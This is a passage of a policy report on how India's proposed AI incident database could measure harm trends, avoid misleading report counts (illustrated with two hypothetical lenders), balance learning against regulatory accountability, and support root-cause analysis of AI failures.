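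Trends are harder to infer from the reports, because their number can rise for different reasons. Mengesha and colleagues distinguish three: people may have become more willing to report, they may be using AI more, or each use may have become more harmful. The AI Incident Database has more than doubled since Paeth and colleagues reviewed it in 2024, and any of the three could explain the growth. Agarwal and Nene found that a few people submit most of its incidents, so AI would have appeared to become safer if a couple of them had stopped submitting.

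Mengesha and colleagues show how much incident counts can mislead. They tried to measure how often chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when American users sought support about suicide or self-harm. The OECD's monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. In the AI Incident Database, the count rose from 2 harms in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, almost entirely because of two entries that each summarised a large number of cases.

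They then made a separate estimate from surveys, web traffic and figures published by OpenAI.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations in which the chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

Chatbots had become safer per conversation, but the number of bad responses still rose by about two-thirds because many more people were using them. A company could fairly cite the falling share of bad responses, even though a health ministry would have good reason to worry about the rising total. The estimate is rough because it assumes that other chatbots behave much like ChatGPT. After allowing for the uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues found only a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per use had fallen.

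Almost none of this estimate came from incident reports. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that for harms that are very common, or too private for people to report, governments need surveys and data from the companies that run the systems. India would probably learn more about how often wrongful refusals happen by surveying a few thousand pensioners than by collecting voluntary reports for years.

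Deliberate misuse is even harder to measure, because criminals don't disclose their attempts and failed attacks usually go unreported, so nobody knows how many there were. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for either cyberattacks or deepfake scams. This seriously limits the Indian database, since deepfakes are one of the main concerns of the PSA's office.

### Why counts mislead: two lenders

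Suppose two Indian lenders use AI to decide on loans and report wrongful refusals to the database. Lender A is large and reports conscientiously, while Lender B is small and reports only a fifth of its incidents.

| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports in a year | 40 | 10 |
| Loan decisions in a year | 2,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Reports per million decisions | 20 | 100 |
| Share of incidents reported | 80% | 20% |
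| Actual incidents | 50 | 50 |
| Actual incidents per million decisions | 25 | 500 |

Going by the number of reports, A looks four times as bad as B. Dividing by the number of decisions reverses the order and makes B look five times as bad as A. The actual rate also depends on how many incidents each lender left out:

actual rate = reports ÷ (share reported × decisions)

B's rate is 10 ÷ (0.2 × 100,000), or 500 per million decisions, 20 times A's. An official who sent auditors to the lender with the most reports would send them to A, which is safer and more honest than B.

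The database would supply only the top row of the table. Officials need usage figures for the second row, and a question on the incident form would not be enough, because a lender with no incidents to report would not fill in the form, and officials would not learn how many decisions it had made. The Reserve Bank could ask every lender for an annual total, and departments could report their totals to the registry of government AI systems that Raju and Ravindran propose.

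The share of incidents reported is harder to find, because it requires evidence of incidents that the lender left out. Auditors could re-examine a random sample of loan decisions. But B wrongly refuses an applicant only once in every 2,000 decisions, so a sample of 2,000 would have more than a one-in-three chance of containing no incidents. At A, auditors would need to check 40,000 decisions to expect to find one. If one application in ten ends in refusal, they could cut this work by 90% by checking only refusals.

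Analysts could check for missing reports more cheaply by using complaints. Suppose 20 of B's wrongly refused applicants complained to the lender, and analysts find only 4 of those cases in the database. This suggests that B reports about a fifth of its incidents, so its 10 reports imply roughly 50 incidents. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate animal populations. The estimate is very rough with such small numbers, since finding 2 matches instead of 4 would double it to 100. The estimate would also be too low if complaints prompt the lender to file reports. MeitY's committee wants complaints systems to be separate from the database, but the two could still share reference numbers so that analysts can look for matches.

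These calculations also assume that the lenders count incidents in the same way. Paeth and colleagues illustrate this difficulty with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The editors could count the scandal as one incident or count the harm to each family separately. It is also unclear when the scandal began or ended. If lender A files a record for each refused applicant and lender B files one for each software fault, comparing their totals is pointless. India should have one record per fault, with fields for the number of people affected and the dates of the first and last known cases.

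### Audits and regulatory action

Reports could give a regulator what it needs to choose whom to audit: the names of the organisation and the product, and some reason to suspect a problem. They would be less useful as proof, because many would be unverified and the most detailed would come from the organisation under suspicion. An auditor can collect better evidence directly from that organisation's files and logs. Reports are most useful for identifying a suspect product, particularly when several customers describe the same fault, and least useful for ranking companies.

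Audits and regulatory action are also the uses most likely to discourage reporting. The law firm AMLEGALS also says the database is meant to inform regulatory interventions, so this purpose does not seem to be an error in one press report. In finance, the Reserve Bank's FREE-AI committee has proposed both incident reporting and risk-based audits, according to NeGD. A bank would reasonably ask whether filing a report makes an audit more likely.

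Wei and Heim argue in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that a reporting system can in theory serve both learning and accountability, but that few do, because the two goals tend to require opposite designs. For example, suppose a regulator fines lender B on the basis of its 10 reports. The next year B has another 50 incidents but reports only 2 of them. It now has 20 reports per million decisions, the same as A, so it looks as safe as A even though the fine prevented no wrongful refusals.

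### Ways to resolve the conflict

Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need separate systems, each with one goal. They cite NASA's reporting system and the National Transportation Safety Board as examples of systems for learning. The Board investigates American transport accidents but has no regulatory power. Companies have an incentive to take part because they get access to information about the accident.

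The office that runs the database could tell the Reserve Bank of India that a particular credit model wrongly refuses loans to many women, without saying which lenders reported it. The Reserve Bank could then use its own powers to examine every lender that uses the model, so those that filed reports wouldn't be singled out. A report of serious harm that is still going on is a harder case, because the office can't decently keep quiet about it. The office should therefore state in advance which emergencies it will pass on to regulators with the lender's name.

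Another option is limited immunity, for which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites American aviation as a precedent. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests protecting companies from liability, or giving them credit for good faith, when they disclose near misses. Near misses are a sensible place to start because no victim loses a claim. When harm has occurred, the FREE-AI committee's conditions for leniency would be a reasonable limit on immunity, since lenders would still have to compensate their customers.

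Immunity is also compatible with compulsory reporting. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) gives the example of EU aviation law, which combines compulsory and voluntary reporting with the removal of identifying details and a "just culture", in which people are not punished for honest mistakes. This precedent is useful, but easier to apply to a pilot or mechanic than to a company whose managers chose to save money on testing.

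Releasing anonymised data would help only partly, because *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that a rare combination of categories can still identify an organisation. The database could withhold any combination that applies to fewer than, say, five organisations. But new threats are rare at first, so this rule would hide the cases that other organisations most need to know about. Anonymised data are therefore better suited to annual statistics than to urgent warnings.

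Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, recommend starting with compulsory reports for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary reports for everything else, as in American aviation. This would make the conflict in India's proposal easier to manage. Regulators could investigate and punish on the basis of the compulsory reports, while the law barred them from seeing the voluntary ones. Before filing a report, a lender would know which rules applied.

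### Better controls

Improving a control requires knowing why it failed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), as summarised by Sidhu and colleagues, distinguishes faults in the system, such as poor training data, from the circumstances in which it was working, such as the tools it could use, and from errors, such as misunderstanding a request. In the invented Bihar case, the debt-collection agent misunderstood Bhojpuri speakers, perhaps because its training data included too little Bhojpuri, which more recordings would address. It could also recommend home visits without a person checking the call, a weakness that a human check would address. An engineer could not tell which weakness to fix from a borrower's report that "the company sent a collector for no reason".

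The necessary details are in logs and technical records, which *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* finds are missing from public databases. Companies worry about liability, and privacy rules may also stop them from keeping or sharing logs. The IIT Madras form includes questions for expert reporters about some of these details, so it would be more useful than a news tracker if companies answer fully.

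Compulsory reporting would not completely solve the problem. Paeth and colleagues point out that some facts cannbe recovered, because the company never logged them or somebody destroyed the logs. Establishing causation also means asking what would have happened without the AI. A human caller who spoke no Bhojpuri might also have sent the collector. The editors therefore recommend designing for uncertainty, and one of the two taxonomies they reviewed marks each technical finding as "known" or "potential". CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* proposes a safety board to investigate the root causes of the most important cases. India would learn more from ten thorough investigations a year than from thousands of reports whose stated causes are guesses.

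The form would need specific questions about the techno-legal controls that the PSA's office favours. The office wants AI-generated media to carry persistent identifiers that show its origin. A report on a deepfake video should therefore record whether the video had an identifier when the victim saw it, and whether the identifier was still there after reposting. If reports showed that identifiers usually disappear when people forward videos on a messaging service, engineers would know where the control is failing.

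According to DT Next, bias from training data can be permanent, so reports can also arrive too late to repair a system. They would still help developers choose better data for the next model, and might persuade a department to stop using the current one.

To test the committee's view that existing statutes are enough, policymakers need to know whether victims obtained a remedy and under which law. The organisation responsible is a poor source for this, since it may consider a case closed when the victim has given up. Court files and complaint records would be better.

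### Whether incident data changes practice

The AI Incident Database was created to stop AI failures from being repeated. *From Incidents to Insights* reports that its intended users were mainly product managers, risk officers and engineers in companies. Paeth and colleagues describe a "Risk Checklists" feature that lets developers find past incidents involving systems with similar goals or methods. A team building a pension app could use it to learn how face matching has failed elsewhere. Sidhu and colleagues report that researchers have also used incident collections to find recurring harms and to compare what developers worry about with what actually goes wrong.

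There is much less evidence that any of this has made AI safer. Sidhu and colleagues stress that collecting incidents does not in itself produce learning or reduce risk, and they find no agreement on what the reports are for. Wei and Heim think independent databases lack the information and the industry and government support needed to learn from incidents. They contrast these databases with an American database of dam failures, to which government programmes, engineers and professional bodies contribute. Eight of the nine safety-critical industries they studied had reporting systems beyond independent databases.

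*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) comes closer to measuring whether companies take incidents seriously. It compares 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclosed in filings to the US securities regulator. A match does not show changed behaviour, because a company can disclose a type of risk without fixing anything. When a filing does not mention the risk, the incident may have cost the company nothing, or the company may have left the cost out.

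India could collect better evidence of whether warnings work if it planned for this from the start. Suppose the database is used to warn every pension office in a state that version 2.4 of the face-matching app fails on people over 70. Reports of wrongful refusals might well go up afterwards even if the offices are wrongly refusing fewer people, because staff now know what to look for. The number of reports is a bad measure of whether the warning worked. The welfare department should instead take random samples of refusals from before and after the warning, check the pensioners' papers, and compare the share of people over 70 who tried to use the app and were wrongly turned away.
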